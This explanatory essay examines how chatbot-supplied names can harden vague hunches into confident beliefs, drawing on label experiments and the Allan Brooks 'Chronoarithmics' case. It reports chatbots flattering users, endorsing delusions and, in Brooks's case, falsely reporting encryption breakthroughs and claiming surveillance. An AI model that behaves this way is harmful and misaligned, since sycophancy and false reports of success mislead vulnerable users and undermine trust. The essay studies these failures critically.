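# How AI-supplied vocabulary can harden half-formed beliefs into confident positions

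## What does it mean for a word to harden a belief?

A word hardens a belief when it makes a person more confident in the belief, or more committed to it, without matching new evidence or better accuracy. When someone types a hunch or a loose impression into a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, the reply often includes a name for it and a definition. The name can help the person look up the idea and explain it to others, but it may also leave them surer than they have reason to be. Half-formed beliefs, meaning intuitions that a person leans towards but has not stated precisely, tested or committed to, are probably the most open to hardening. Psychologists have studied labels, explanations and certainty for decades, but mostly without chatbots, so much of the case about chatbots is inferred from related findings.

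Suppose that after a year of planning meetings, an employee senses that colleagues agree to plans they privately doubt. The only evidence is some sighs, a remark by the coffee machine, and one plan that everybody approved and nobody then worked on. The employee describes this to a chatbot. The chatbot might answer with an established term, a label already in use in a community. For example, it might call the situation "pluralistic ignorance", social psychologists' name for when most members of a group privately reject a view but assume that most of the others accept it. Or it might use a coined term, a label made up for the occasion, such as "consent drift", which it defines as a group's gradual slide into plans that no member would have chosen alone.

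Both replies sound apt, but neither adds any facts about the office, because the chatbot's only information about it is what the employee typed. Each term also implies more than the employee said. Pluralistic ignorance requires colleagues to be wrong about one another, so it doesn't describe people who nod because they fear the manager or want to go to lunch. "Consent drift" implies a change over time, which the employee never mentioned.

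### Five steps

The claim that the name hardens the hunch runs together at least five effects, and any of them could happen without the others.

1. The pattern seems real. A scatter of impressions becomes one thing that the office "has". An experimenter could test this by asking how likely it is that most colleagues doubt the current plan.
2. The pattern seems explained. If someone asks why people nod along, the employee can now answer "pluralistic ignorance". Whether that explains anything depends on whether the employee can say what keeps people quiet and what would make them speak.
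3. Other people seem to know about it. Words usually come from somewhere, so a name hints at researchers or managers who have met the same thing before. For pluralistic ignorance the hint is true. For consent drift it is false, and the employee may not be able to tell which from the reply alone.
4. The employee's own stance feels settled. "Something is off in those meetings" turns into "I think we have a consent drift problem".
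5. The stance becomes easier to defend. The employee has an opening sentence for a talk with the manager, and possibly an answer to every objection as well: if a colleague insists that the plan is good, that too can pass for consent drift.

A study can support one step without supporting the others. Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), in *The explanatory effect of a label*, tested whether people find an explanation of someone's behaviour more satisfying when it includes a name, which bears on the second step and hardly at all on the fifth. Before running their experiments, they listed what a name might imply to a reader, including that the behaviour is stable, that it has an underlying cause, and that some authority recognises the category. A made-up word could give all of these impressions, but only an established term has a community that uses it, so the two labels in the meeting example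 should differ most at the third step.

### Three older warnings

Francis Bacon warned about the first step in *New Organon* (1620). He called one family of habitual errors the "idols of the market-place" because they arise from talk, which is how people associate. People believe that their reason governs their words, Bacon wrote, but "words react on the understanding". He divided these idols into names of things that do not exist, such as Fortune and the Element of Fire, and "confused and ill-defined" names of real things. Consent drift may turn out to belong in the first group. Pluralistic ignorance would belong in the second if people used it to describe every quiet meeting.

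The chatbot's tidy definition would not have reassured Bacon. He thought the definitions learned men use to protect themselves do not "set the matter right", because definitions are made of more words. For questions about the natural world, he wanted people to go back to particular instances. In the meeting example, the colleagues are the particular instances.

Molière was mocking something closer to the second step. In *Le Malade imaginaire* (1673), examiners ask a would-be doctor why opium makes people sleep. He answers that opium contains a "dormitive virtue", whose nature is to stupefy the senses, and a chorus declares him worthy to join the learned body. His explanation is circular because it restates what it was meant to explain, but it still earns him a place among people who talk that way. Giffin and colleagues partly defend the candidate. The medieval scholars Molière was mocking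 believed such terms referred to a real power inside the substance, so the phrase could at least point towards a cause that nobody had yet identified.

John Stuart Mill stated the general point most directly, in a note to the 1869 edition of his father's *Analysis of the Phenomena of the Human Mind*. He observed that people have always tended to suppose that whatever has a name must be an entity with an existence of its own. When they could find no such entity, they concluded that it was mysterious instead of considering that it might not exist. Mill and Bacon were reporting what they had noticed in other thinkers, and Molière was writing a comedy, so their remarks are useful for forming hypotheses but do not show how large the effect is or how often it occurs.

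### Confidence, accuracy and calibration

Measuring the effect takes three terms. Confidence is how probable a person takes a claim to be, whether they give a percentage or tick a point on a scale. Accuracy is how often claims of that sort turn out true. Calibration is the match between the two. A person who attaches 80 per cent to each of a hundred claims is well calibrated if about eighty of them are true. If only fifty-five are true, the person is overconfident by 25 percentage points:

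overconfidence = average confidence − share of claims that are true

A single belief cannot show whether someone is calibrated. If the employee is 80 per cent sure that most colleagues doubt the plan, and an anonymous poll finds that they like it, the employee may still be well calibrated, because a well-calibrated person should expect to be wrong about one in five such beliefs. A test therefore needs many employees with similar hunches and a way to find out the truth in each office.

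The employee probably holds both a factual belief, "Most of my colleagues privately doubt this plan," and an attitude, "This is a bad way to run a team." Tormala and Rucker (2025), in the handbook chapter *Attitudes*, define an attitude as a person's general evaluation of something. A poll can check the factual belief but can't settle the evaluation, though evidence can support the evaluation well or badly. Most of the relevant research on certainty concerns attitudes, so applying it to factual hunches requires a further inference.

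### Being clear and being right

Attitude certainty is how sure a person is of an attitude, and it has two parts. Clarity is the sense of knowing what one's attitude is, and correctness is the sense that it is the right one to have. A voter may be sure they dislike a candidate and still think that reasonable people could like the candidate.

Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker (2007), in *Unpacking attitude certainty*, showed in four experiments that the two parts of certainty, clarity and correctness, respond to different things. The first experiment used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which questionnaire answers rise and fall together, and supported treating the two as separate. In the second, repeatedly expressing an attitude raised clarity. In the third, undergraduates gave their opinion of a new university policy, and the experimenters then told some of them that most other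 students agreed and others that very few did, whatever the student's own opinion had been. Those who heard that they were in the majority became more certain, particularly that they were correct. In the fourth, clarity and correctness each made people more resistant to a message arguing against their view.

None of these experiments gave anyone a name for an opinion, but parts of a chatbot conversation closely resemble both manipulations. Once the phrase "consent drift" has appeared, the employee is likely to reuse it in later messages, stating the same view in the same words each time, which resembles repeated expression. An impression that experts already know the pattern resembles news of a majority. If the resemblance holds, a label could raise clarity through the fourth step and correctness through the third.

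The rise in clarity may be legitimate. People have some authority over what they themselves think, and an employee who reads the definition of pluralistic ignorance and recognises it ("yes, each of them thinks they're the only one") has learned how to state a thought that was vague before. But to be entitled to more confidence that the thought is correct, the employee needs to learn something about the colleagues, or about how often such impressions prove right, and a good phrase supplies neither. So someone can leave the chat knowing much better what they suspect but with no better reason to suspect it, and they may find it hard to tell a gain in clarity from a gain in correctness. The two tend to rise and fall together, as Tormala and Rucker note, even though experiments can separate them.

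Clarity can also go wrong by itself. Perhaps the employee's original unease was about a frightening manager, and the definition replaced it with a related thought that was easier to put into words. A team at Iowa State University studied something close to this in *Values and attitude certainty* (2022). In their first study, 190 undergraduates read an editorial against civil rights policies and wrote down their thoughts about it. Some of them then received a bogus computer score, the "Value Basis Index", for how far those thoughts rested on their important values. One group was given 9 out of 10 and another 2 out of 10, while a control group got no score.

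On a nine-point scale, clarity averaged 6.36 in the high-score group, 5.57 in the low-score group and 5.59 in the control group. Attitudes did not differ reliably between the groups, and the students had written their thoughts before seeing any score, so the scores could not have changed what they wrote. The students had learned nothing true about the policies or themselves, yet the high-score group was surer of what it thought. The researchers concluded that the feedback had not affected correctness, but this is less secure than the finding about clarity, because correctness was also highest in the high-score group (5.57, against 5.18 and 4.92) and the difference only just missed statistical significance.

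In the two later studies, greater clarity led participants to believe that they had thought hard about the opposing message and successfully resisted it. It also increased their intention to act on their view. So even clarity, the more benign part of certainty, can contribute to the fifth step. Correctness seems to make people more combative. The same paper cites earlier work in which correctness, unlike clarity, was associated with a competitive way of handling disagreement.

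But feeling sure of an attitude does not always make it harder to change. Clarkson and colleagues, in *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008), proposed that certainty amplifies whatever effect an attitude already tends to have. In one of their experiments, which Tormala and Rucker describe, participants read about a new department store and then received a message challenging their opinion of it. Those who were more certain resisted the message more if their feelings about the store were consistent, but gave way more easily if their feelings were mixed. This matters because many half-formed beliefs must be mixed. An employee who is irritated by the meetings but fond of the team might leave the chat sounding very sure, then abandon the whole idea at the manager's first good reply. Experimenters should therefore measure how settled a stance feels separately from how well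 it survives an objection.

### What would count as hardening

A clean test of hardening would start with, say, three hundred employees in different firms who all have the same hunch about their meetings. A third of them would read a plain description of the pattern, a third would read the same description with the term "pluralistic ignorance" added, and a third would read it with "consent drift" added. Everyone would then estimate how likely it is that most of their colleagues privately doubt the current plan, and an anonymous poll in each office would show whether they do. Suppose the plain-description group averages 60 per cent confidence and the "consent drift" group 75, while the polls confirm the hunch in 60 per cent of offices in both groups. The coined term would then have hardened the belief, because it added 15 points of confidence and no accuracy.

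A name that helped people judge their situation more accurately would raise some people's confidence and lower others'. Given a sharp definition, some employees would remember that their colleagues argue openly over lunch, and would become less confident. Others would recall three people each confiding the same doubt, and would become more confident. Average confidence might barely change while the individual answers got closer to the truth. If a name makes nearly everyone more confident, whatever their office is like, there is much more reason to suspect it. For the same reason, Bacon advised taking extra care with ideas that the mind "seizes and dwells upon with peculiar satisfaction".

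A belief can harden even if it is true. Even if the poll proves the employee right, the jump from 60 to 75 was still unjustified by anything the employee had learned. An unjustified jump can also improve calibration, though only by luck, when people have been too timid about a hunch that is usually right. The definition therefore needs to include both evidence and accuracy. The established term complicates the comparison because it can lead the employee to actual studies of groups that behave this way, and how far those studies should raise confidence about one office is a question of probability.

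Researchers need to measure commitment separately from confidence, since people can become attached to a view without changing how likely they think it is to be true. One option is to offer every employee the poll result and count how many in each group choose to see it. Tormala and Rucker report that how much people feel they know about a topic often correlates only weakly with their actual knowledge, and that those who feel knowledgeable tend to be less interested in new information. If employees with a name for their hunch turned down the result more often than employees with only the description, that would be a sign of hardening, even if both groups stated the same confidence.

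## How do chatbots turn a vague remark into a named idea?

A chatbot names an idea the way it writes any reply, by continuing a text. Its language model uses the conversation so far to estimate how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. So when the employee types that colleagues agree to plans they privately doubt, the model produces a plausible continuation without checking whether this is true of the office. Experts in books and articles often respond to a puzzling description by naming what it describes, and a model that has learned from those texts can easily do the same.

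Training probably makes the reply more admiring too. Companies adjust their models using people's ratings of replies. People like to hear they are great, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the New York Times in an investigation that DT Next republished as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. Training on these ratings is one source of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

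### Picking up the framing, then a reading

The employee already treats the colleagues' doubt as a fact, and the most likely continuation of the message will too. Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026), in *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, describe an example from February 2023, when the journalist Kevin Roose asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot who had trained it. It answered Alice, Bob and Carol, which are stock names in textbook examples. When Roose asked for their last names, it gave Smith, Jones and Lee, and added a story about each person. Roose had phrased his questions as if the chatbot knew such people, so it supplied them.

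A remark about something else can also change how a chatbot interprets an event. In *Reading Too Much Into It?*, Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put together 604 short AI-written accounts of someone behaving ambiguously towards the narrator. They asked eight language models to list as many plausible explanations for the behaviour as they could. In some versions, the narrator first mentioned symptoms of depression or social anxiety. These symptoms added no information about the event, but the share of negative explanations rose from 30.5 per cent to 38.9 per cent when the narrator mentioned depression symptoms and to 33.6 per cent when the narrator mentioned social anxiety symptoms.

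These first answers were mostly tentative. When the prompt mentioned no symptoms, the models gave only about 5 per cent of their explanations with high certainty, which is unsurprising because the prompt asked for a long list. The researchers then sent three follow-up messages in which the narrator kept returning to the event without adding any facts. The last one asked for a clear answer, and by then the models sounded surer. Some of this was compliance with the request. But the models sounded less certain when the researchers sent the same request without the earlier follow-ups, so the repeated questioning seems to have added some certainty too.

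The researchers also scored how reassuring the answers were. Each interpretation counted as +1 if it implied goodwill towards the narrator, −1 if it implied hostility or rejection, and 0 otherwise. They multiplied this by one third for a mere possibility, two thirds for a preferred explanation and 1 for high certainty, then took the average:

score = average of (direction × certainty)

For example, a reply that gave a kind motive as the preferred explanation, and a hostile and a neutral motive as possible ones, would score (2/3 − 1/3 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 11 per cent. Over the four turns, the answers became more reassuring as well as firmer, with the average score rising from 3.8 to 17.7 per cent for narrators who mentioned no symptoms and from 5.2 to 23.4 per cent for those who mentioned social anxiety.

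All eight models were open-weight systems, such as Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3.1, that are less capable than today's leading models. No users took part, and the task was to explain behaviour, which is only part of what happens when a chatbot names a pattern. Still, someone who keeps bringing the same worry to a chatbot will probably get firmer answers even if they have learned nothing new about it.

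### Finding a word, or making one

Once a chatbot has interpreted a remark, it can name the idea with an existing term or a new one. Many texts use "pluralistic ignorance" near descriptions of groups like the employee's, so the phrase is a probable continuation. If no stock phrase fits, the model may generate a new one, because it has learned how English builds words and compounds. Unless the chatbot also looks the term up, the process is the same in both cases, so it can present a coined term as confidently as an established one.

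In *"Actorive"??*, a May 2026 guest post on the linguistics blog Language Log, Rips describes a discussion of grammar in which a language model repeatedly used the adjective "actorive". Rips could not find the word in the Oxford English Dictionary or anywhere else. Asked if it was a real word, the model answered "No — not really" and suggested "agentive", which linguists do use. It added that it had compressed a recurring contrast into a reusable label. A commenter objected that such self-explanations are among the least reliable things a model produces, and Rips agreed. But the pattern is visible in the word itself, which looks like "causative" and "stative".

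Google's AI also gave the word a false history, suggesting that "actorive" might be an archaic or reconstructed variant from early phonetic research, or perhaps mistranscribed Latin. Another commenter found the same letters in a Latin quotation, where they are a form of *actor* plus a suffix meaning "or". A user who searched for the word to see whether other people knew it could have concluded that they did.

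"Actorive" was easy to miss because the prose around it was mostly nouns and adjectives, in phrases like "direct actorive eventuality recovery". A reader who is already struggling with "eventuality recovery" has little reason to stop at the word before it. We can't tell from one chat how often models write like this, but we can see what a noun phrase can hide. Shortening "My colleagues nodded at a plan they doubted" to "consent drift" removes the colleagues and the plan, so a listener is less likely to ask which ones are meant.

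### From pi to Chronoarithmics

The best-documented case of a chatbot naming a vague idea is extreme. On 6 May 2025, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Ontario who had not finished high school, watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son. He then asked ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms, and it gave an ordinary, correct definition. According to *Man vs. Machine*, a profile of Brooks (Milton, 2026), he next wondered whether perfect circles exist in nature, and remarked that mathematics "seems like a 2D approach to a 4D world". ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Brooks then suggested that numbers might change over time, and only 36 messages after his first question, ChatGPT told him he had "pierced the veil".

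Toner, who reviewed the transcript, thought ChatGPT's praise for the 2D remark was the turning point. Until then its replies had been fairly straightforward. By midnight it had called Brooks's ideas about "temporal math" revolutionary, and had answered "not even remotely crazy" when he asked if he sounded delusional.

According to the theory, numbers are not static but can "emerge" over time. ChatGPT proposed trying it on the knapsack problem, the puzzle of fitting the most valuable set of items into a limited space, and guided Brooks through running code he did not understand. Milton writes that Brooks was obsessed within 48 hours. By the evening of 8 May he was planning to post a patent application. At some point the theory became "Chronoarithmics", and ChatGPT soon reported that it had used the theory to break the encryption that protects banks and governments. On 15 May Brooks began warning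 security agencies and cryptographers. Almost nobody replied, and ChatGPT told him that at least one national security agency was probably watching him.

Brooks spent about 300 hours in the conversation over 21 days and asked for a reality check more than 50 times. He wrote around 90,000 words and received over a million from ChatGPT. New York Times reporters showed the material to the mathematician Terence Tao, who said it blurred precise technical terms with informal meanings of the same words. ChatGPT first wrote real programs for the encryption work, but when these made little progress, it reported successes that had not happened.

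Brooks stopped believing in his supposed discovery on 24 May. He described it to Google's Gemini as a hypothetical, and Gemini's answer put the chance that it was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He spent half an hour copying each chatbot's answers into the other until ChatGPT changed its answer to say that none of it was real.

### Who came up with the name?

Accounts differ on how Brooks's framework got its name. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), which sets out his claims against OpenAI, alleges that ChatGPT "came up with a name" for it. The New York Times reporters write that ChatGPT "called" it Chronoarithmics, and Milton uses the word "dubbed". But Futurism, a technology news site, reports that Brooks asked ChatGPT for help naming it because "temporal math" was already taken. They settled on "chronoarithmics" because it had a "strong, clear identity" and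 hinted at numbers interacting with time.

These accounts can all be true. According to Milton, ChatGPT had offered early on to name the theory. Brooks may have accepted, and ChatGPT may then have suggested the word. Brooks had good reason to leave any such request out of his complaint against OpenAI, and as far as the reporting shows, the complaint's version has not been tested at trial. A February 2026 filing in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) listed his suit among several that the court was to handle together.

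Nobody gives an exact date for the name or measures how convinced Brooks was before and after it. Milton introduces it after the patent plans of 8 May, which suggests that Brooks's conviction was already rising. Futurism describes the naming before most of the reality checks. Neither writer was trying to settle the order, though, and a plainer label, "temporal math", had apparently existed since the first day. The new name is therefore very unlikely to have started the belief, but it may have strengthened it.

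Brooks still had doubts. At the time, he was asking whether the story he and ChatGPT had built existed only inside the conversation, and at one point he wrote that he had lost his mind. In January 2026, he told Michigan Public (2026) that he had "fully believed" the story, but his belief seems to have gone up and down more than that suggests.

The name was useful when Brooks wrote to strangers. One of his LinkedIn messages began "I have developed a mathematical framework called Chronoarithmics" and then described a system within it called "ChronoCrack". He could hardly have introduced "some thoughts about numbers and time" the same way. This fits the fifth step, in which a name makes a stance easier to present and defend. But Brooks may have been just as convinced without the name.

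At some point the theory's name also changed to "chromoarithmics", which would suggest colour instead of time, but the theory stayed the same. Futurism says that Brooks made a typing error and ChatGPT adopted it, while Milton attributes the variants to ChatGPT. If a community had been using the term, someone would presumably have noticed the change.

Many other things could have helped convince Brooks. He was receiving constant praise and reports of successful tests, his friends were excited, and he was sleeping badly and using more cannabis. The psychiatrist Nina Vasan, who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. Brooks's therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional, and Brooks himself rejected the idea that cannabis had played a part. It is impossible to say how much the name "Chronoarithmics" contributed without comparing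 Brooks to a similar person who had the same three weeks but no name for the theory.

### A new story for every doubt

Roine and colleagues think the conversation was held together by its plot. They read the published parts of Brooks's chats as literary scholars would, and use the term "affirmative narration" for the way the chatbot tells a story by affirming the user. They compare it to the "yes, and" rule in improvised theatre, under which performers accept whatever a partner offers and add to it. Stage performers also create tension and resist each other, but the chatbot just keeps agreeing, which the scholars call "yes, and yes".

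In their reading, the chatbot often takes what it adds from a "masterplot", a story template that the culture already knows well. With Brooks, each template turned a doubt that might have ended the story into a reason to continue it. When he pointed out that he had not finished school, ChatGPT brought up Leonardo da Vinci and Michael Faraday, which made him the lone inventor. When he wanted proof, the story became a thriller in which he had broken the world's encryption and needed to warn everyone. When nobody answered his warnings, the story explained the silence as a conspiracy.

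A name fits easily into the lone-inventor story, where the hero has a named theory. According to Futurism, ChatGPT followed the naming by asking if Brooks was ready to start framing the "core principles under this new name". There were hardly any principles yet, so the name gave the two of them something to fill in. The same could happen on a smaller scale to the employee, who might accept the term "consent drift" and be reading about its three warning signs ten minutes later.

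This is an interpretation of one man's chats, and Roine and colleagues acknowledge that Brooks, now an advocate for safer chatbots, probably chose excerpts that support his views. They also suggest that the model learned to use masterplots because its makers wanted to maximise engagement. OpenAI disputes that aim. Its safety research lead told the New York Times that the company wants users to return regularly but not to stay for hours. The transcripts show the stories changing as Brooks's doubts changed, but we can't determine from them what the training rewarded.

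### Nineteen conversations that went wrong

Researchers need more than one person's chats to find out whether such patterns recur. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The researchers wrote 28 codes for things a message might do and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to check every message for them. Signs of sycophancy appeared in more than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages according to the paper's text, or more than 70 per cent according to the caption of its chart. Nine of the 19 logs involved new pseudoscientific theories.

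Several of the codes describe what chatbots do with a user's idea. In 36.3 per cent of their messages, the chatbots restated something the user had said. In the codebook's example, a user had described a magnetic energy system, and the chatbot replied that they had "essentially outlined" a system for storing energy "in a stable plasma arc". In 37.5 per cent, the chatbots gave the user or the idea grand significance. This code covers only claims of historical, cosmic or spiritual importance, not ordinary compliments. Another code covers replies that explain away contrary evidence. One reply assured a user that a failed first run did not mean the idea was wrong, because they were "still in Phase 1".

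The researchers noticed that chatbots often rephrased what a user had said, extended it, and then told the user how important it was. One user mentioned a discussion about whether an AI's inability to feel stillness might stop it from being sentient. The chatbot called this "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy". In one log, after a user asked for mind-blowing insights about reality, the chatbot created a physics framework named "Stillness Wave Theory", which the two then developed together.

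None of the study's 28 codes covers naming. The code for restatement excludes replies that add new content or merely repeat a single term, so a reply that offered "Stillness Wave Theory" and its definition might count only as praise or grand significance. The study can therefore show that such names appeared among inflated claims, but not how often chatbots supplied them or what happened to people's confidence afterwards.

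The percentages may also be too high. When Gemini and human raters checked 280 randomly chosen messages against the codes, Gemini found 49 matches, while a majority of the raters found only 25. Agreement varied considerably by code, so the error for sycophancy could be larger or smaller.

The researchers found volunteers through a survey, a support group and journalists, and dropped any log that showed no sign of delusion, so the sample can't show how common such conversations are. It includes no ordinary conversations for comparison either, which matters because, as the researchers point out, several of their codes describe things that also happen in harmless chats. Someone planning a birthday party, for example, might get just as much praise. The logs are not entirely separate from the Brooks case. The researchers thank Brooks for helping to connect them with participants, and one log may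 well be his, because its user believed they had discovered a new branch of mathematics and reported it to the authorities.

Even with a sample like this, researchers could learn more about the effect of names by finding where each coined term first appears and comparing how firmly users stated the idea in the fifty messages before and the fifty after. They would need to do the same for ideas that never got a name, because nearly everything in these conversations grew over time. A controlled experiment that assigned names at random would be better still.

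### How an idea stays in the conversation

A follow-up study of the same 19 people asked who was keeping the false beliefs going. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion, meaning that it treated something impossible or wildly implausible as true. The chatbots did this in 28.6 per cent of their messages and the users in 15.3 per cent. The researchers then built a statistical model in which every endorsement makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades from turn to turn. For a chatbot's message, it works roughly like this:

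log-odds of endorsing = baseline + fading influence of the user's earlier endorsements + fading influence of the chatbot's own

Log-odds are a way of writing probabilities so that separate influences can be added together. The equation for a user's message has the same form, bringing the total to four paths of influence.

| Path | Immediate strength | Half-life, in turns | Average influence |
|---|---|---|---|
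| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot's next reply, but the effect halved in less than one turn. The chatbots' effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer. The model fitted the logs clearly worse without the chatbots' effect on users, which is evidence against the idea that chatbots merely echoed what users would have said anyway. The largest average influence was that of the chatbots' own earlier messages on their later ones, at 1.09, which corresponds to nearly tripling the odds that a message endorses a delusion. Users' influence on themselves was almost as strong per message and lasted about as long, so the chatbots' total was probably higher in large part because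 they endorsed delusions almost twice as often.

This plausibly explains what happens to a name after a chatbot supplies it. Once "Chronoarithmics" enters the conversation, it becomes part of the text the model continues, and each reply that treats it as real makes the next one more likely to do the same. Even if the user has doubts, the word can still appear in the next answer. But this is an inference, since the researchers tracked delusional statements, not terms. They also labelled what people wrote, which may differ from how strongly they believed it. And because nobody varied the chatbots' behaviour, some of the apparent influence could come from the topic itself, since a user and a chatbot who discuss a false theory all night will both keep making false statements about it, regardless of who is influencing whom.

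The New York Times reporters ran a small test that came closer to an experiment. They gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from different points in Brooks's conversation and asked for the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, affirming his supposed breakthroughs. But Gemini had told Brooks in a new chat, without that history, that the odds of the breakthroughs being real were close to zero.

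However, a new chat was not always enough. Milton reports that Brooks had consulted Gemini once before, with prompts he later recognised as leading. Gemini replied then that he would be a modern-day Einstein if chronoarithmics were viable. On 24 May he instead asked how likely it was that someone with such a result was wrong.

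## Does a name make something seem explained?

In experiments, people tend to find an explanation somewhat more satisfying when psychologists add an invented word to it and change nothing else. Brooks's conversations could not show whether a name has this effect, but experiments can, because the experimenter decides at random who sees the name. The participants read about strange behaviour, made-up diseases and flickering stars, and none of them was talking to a chatbot. Some researchers think names have this effect because they suggest a hidden cause, and others because they suggest that a community has knowledge of the thing named.

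### Randy and the painting

Giffin and colleagues wrote four short stories about people behaving oddly. In one, a co-worker tells a man called Randy to take an expensive painting from the office, since nobody else ever looks at it. The co-worker isn't serious, but Randy takes the painting. Half of the readers read that he did so because of "Depathapy", described as a tendency to copy other people and obey commands. The other half read the same sentence without "Depathapy".

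Like the answer of Molière's candidate, the explanation is nearly circular, because it attributes Randy's obeying a command to a tendency to obey commands. The name doesn't make it less circular. The researchers invented the name and used it in all four stories, even though the behaviour differed. In another story, "Depathapy" was a tendency to tremble and become aggressive.

In the first experiment, 160 American online workers each read one story and rated how satisfying the explanation was, from 1 to 7. The average was 3.40 without the name and 4.40 with it, which moved the rating from slightly below the scale's midpoint of 4 to slightly above it. Ratings varied a lot from person to person, and the name accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation.

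The participants then answered 14 other questions, and the name changed several of their answers. Those who saw the name blamed the character less (4.55 against 5.40). They thought it more likely that another person with the same tendency would behave the same way (5.31 against 4.29), and that they would do so themselves in the character's position (4.28 against 2.94). They also saw the tendency as more biological, less psychological, and more likely to have one cause shared by everyone who had it (4.21 against 3.73).

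The name had little effect on other answers. Participants thought the behaviour about equally likely five years earlier or five years later whether or not it had a name (5.57 against 5.55), so the name did not make it seem more permanent. It also made no reliable difference to whether they thought experts recognise the disorder (4.59 against 4.24) or a medical professional had diagnosed it (4.36 against 4.01). This is a little surprising, because "Depathapy" sounds like a word a doctor would use.

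These results bear directly on the second step in hardening, in which a pattern seems explained. They don't show that a name makes a pattern seem more real, because every story stated as a fact that the character had the tendency. The employee with a hunch about meetings, by contrast, doesn't know whether the colleagues secretly disagree. If "consent drift" works like "Depathapy", it will make the nodding feel better explained. The employee may also become surer that the colleagues are hiding doubts, but that is a further inference.

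### A hint of a hidden cause

Giffin and colleagues suspected that readers took the name as a sign of an underlying cause. To test this, they ran the experiment twice more, with 160 new participants each time. In these versions, the text that both groups read included more of what the name might imply.

| What both groups read about the character | Satisfaction with the name | Satisfaction without the name |
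|---|---|---|
| Has a tendency to behave this way | 4.40 | 3.40 |
| Has a condition defined by this tendency | 4.39 | 3.58 |
| Has a condition that causes this tendency | 4.08 | 3.74 |

The name still gave an advantage when both versions called the behaviour a "condition", which suggests it did more than make the behaviour sound like a recognised condition. But when both versions mentioned a condition that *causes* the behaviour, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Stating a cause apparently had the same effect as the name, which makes sense if the name had worked by hinting at a cause.

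The 3.74 in the table is probably a misprint. A rise from 3.58 to 3.74 would suggest that stating a cause hardly improved the unnamed explanation, but the paper reports a significant improvement of 0.41 standard deviations. That is about three quarters of a point, which would put the last average near 4.34. The higher figure would also fit the paper's finding that the name mattered significantly less in the third experiment than in the second, which 3.74 does not. The name's advantage disappeared if 4.34 is right. Even if 3.74 is right, the advantage fell by more than half, and 160 people were too few to distinguish the remainder from chance.

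In the first two experiments, people who saw the name were more inclined to believe in a common cause, and this belief statistically accounted for part of the name's effect on satisfaction. But participants rated their satisfaction before they answered the question about causes, so some may have liked the explanation first and inferred a cause afterwards.

In *Are Symptom Clusters Explanatory*, Wilkenfeld, Asselin and Lombrozo gave every participant the name of a disease but varied the basis for the diagnosis. Participants read about an alien on the planet Zorg whose doctor had diagnosed a mental illness, such as "Gordon's Disease". One group read that Zorg's doctors diagnose the disease when they find a particular cause. Another read that doctors use a list of symptoms that have no single cause, and a third read that doctors pull the name of a disease out of a hat. The group told about a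 cause found that the diagnosis explained the alien's symptoms best, and the group told about the hat found that it explained them worst.

The group with the symptom list fell between the other two, at about the middle of the scale. Many of its members thought that all cases of the disease probably had a common cause, although they had read otherwise. Across the three groups, people who found a common cause more likely also found the diagnosis more explanatory. In a further experiment, some participants read that there was a good practical reason for grouping the symptoms, because patients who had them faced similar risks and needed similar treatment. These participants did not find the diagnosis more explanatory (3.81, against 3.88 when the grouping was described as a historical accident).

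The evidence from Zorg is somewhat shaky, because the researchers excluded about a third of the participants in the main experiment, mostly for failing comprehension or attention checks, and excluded more from the group with a cause than from the others. Still, both sets of experiments fit the idea that people who hear a name assume something must be producing what it names. Psychologists call a strong form of this habit psychological essentialism.

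It is often sensible to suppose that a name refers to a hidden cause. If a doctor tells a parent that a child's rash is measles, the parent learns what is causing it. Some philosophers of science have treated an explanation as a logical deduction from laws of nature, and on that view it shouldn't matter whether part of it has a name. Philosophers who think explanations work by identifying causes can allow that a name helps if it carries information about a cause. "Depathapy" carries none, but readers had no way to know that. Giffin and colleagues named their finding the Explanatory Effect of a Label, but drew no conclusion about whether the preference for names leads to better or worse judgments.

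### A week later

A Russian team, Aslanov, Sudorgina and Kotov (2022), repeated the first experiment in *The Explanatory Effect of a Label*, giving translated stories to 314 people, mostly psychology students. The name again made the explanation more satisfying, though it accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in ratings. It also reduced blame and made people expect the same behaviour from others and from themselves, as it had in the United States.

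However, the name had no detectable effect on belief in a common cause. This is a problem for the hidden-cause account, which holds that the name is satisfying because of that belief. The wording of the question may partly explain the result. The question was about a cause shared by "all and only" the people with the tendency, and a reader could easily suspect that Randy's behaviour had some underlying cause without believing that everyone with the tendency, and nobody else, shared it.

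The team then tested whether the effect lasts. Another 133 students read a story, and a week later they wrote down what they remembered and answered the questions. Of the 68 who had seen "depathapy", only 5 wrote the word down, but 72 per cent described the behaviour as an illness, using words such as "mental disorder", "phobia" or "kleptomania". Only 25 per cent of those who had read the story without the name did so. Those who had seen the name also remembered more of the story, 37 per cent of its facts against 27 per cent.

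Aslanov and colleagues therefore proposed a third account, in which readers used the name to work out what kind of thing they were dealing with. On this account, readers knew that diseases have odd names and can cause odd behaviour, so they classed Randy's behaviour as disease and applied what they already knew about diseases. After that, they no longer needed the word. The researchers see this as a refinement of the hidden-cause account, because people expect a disease to have a cause.

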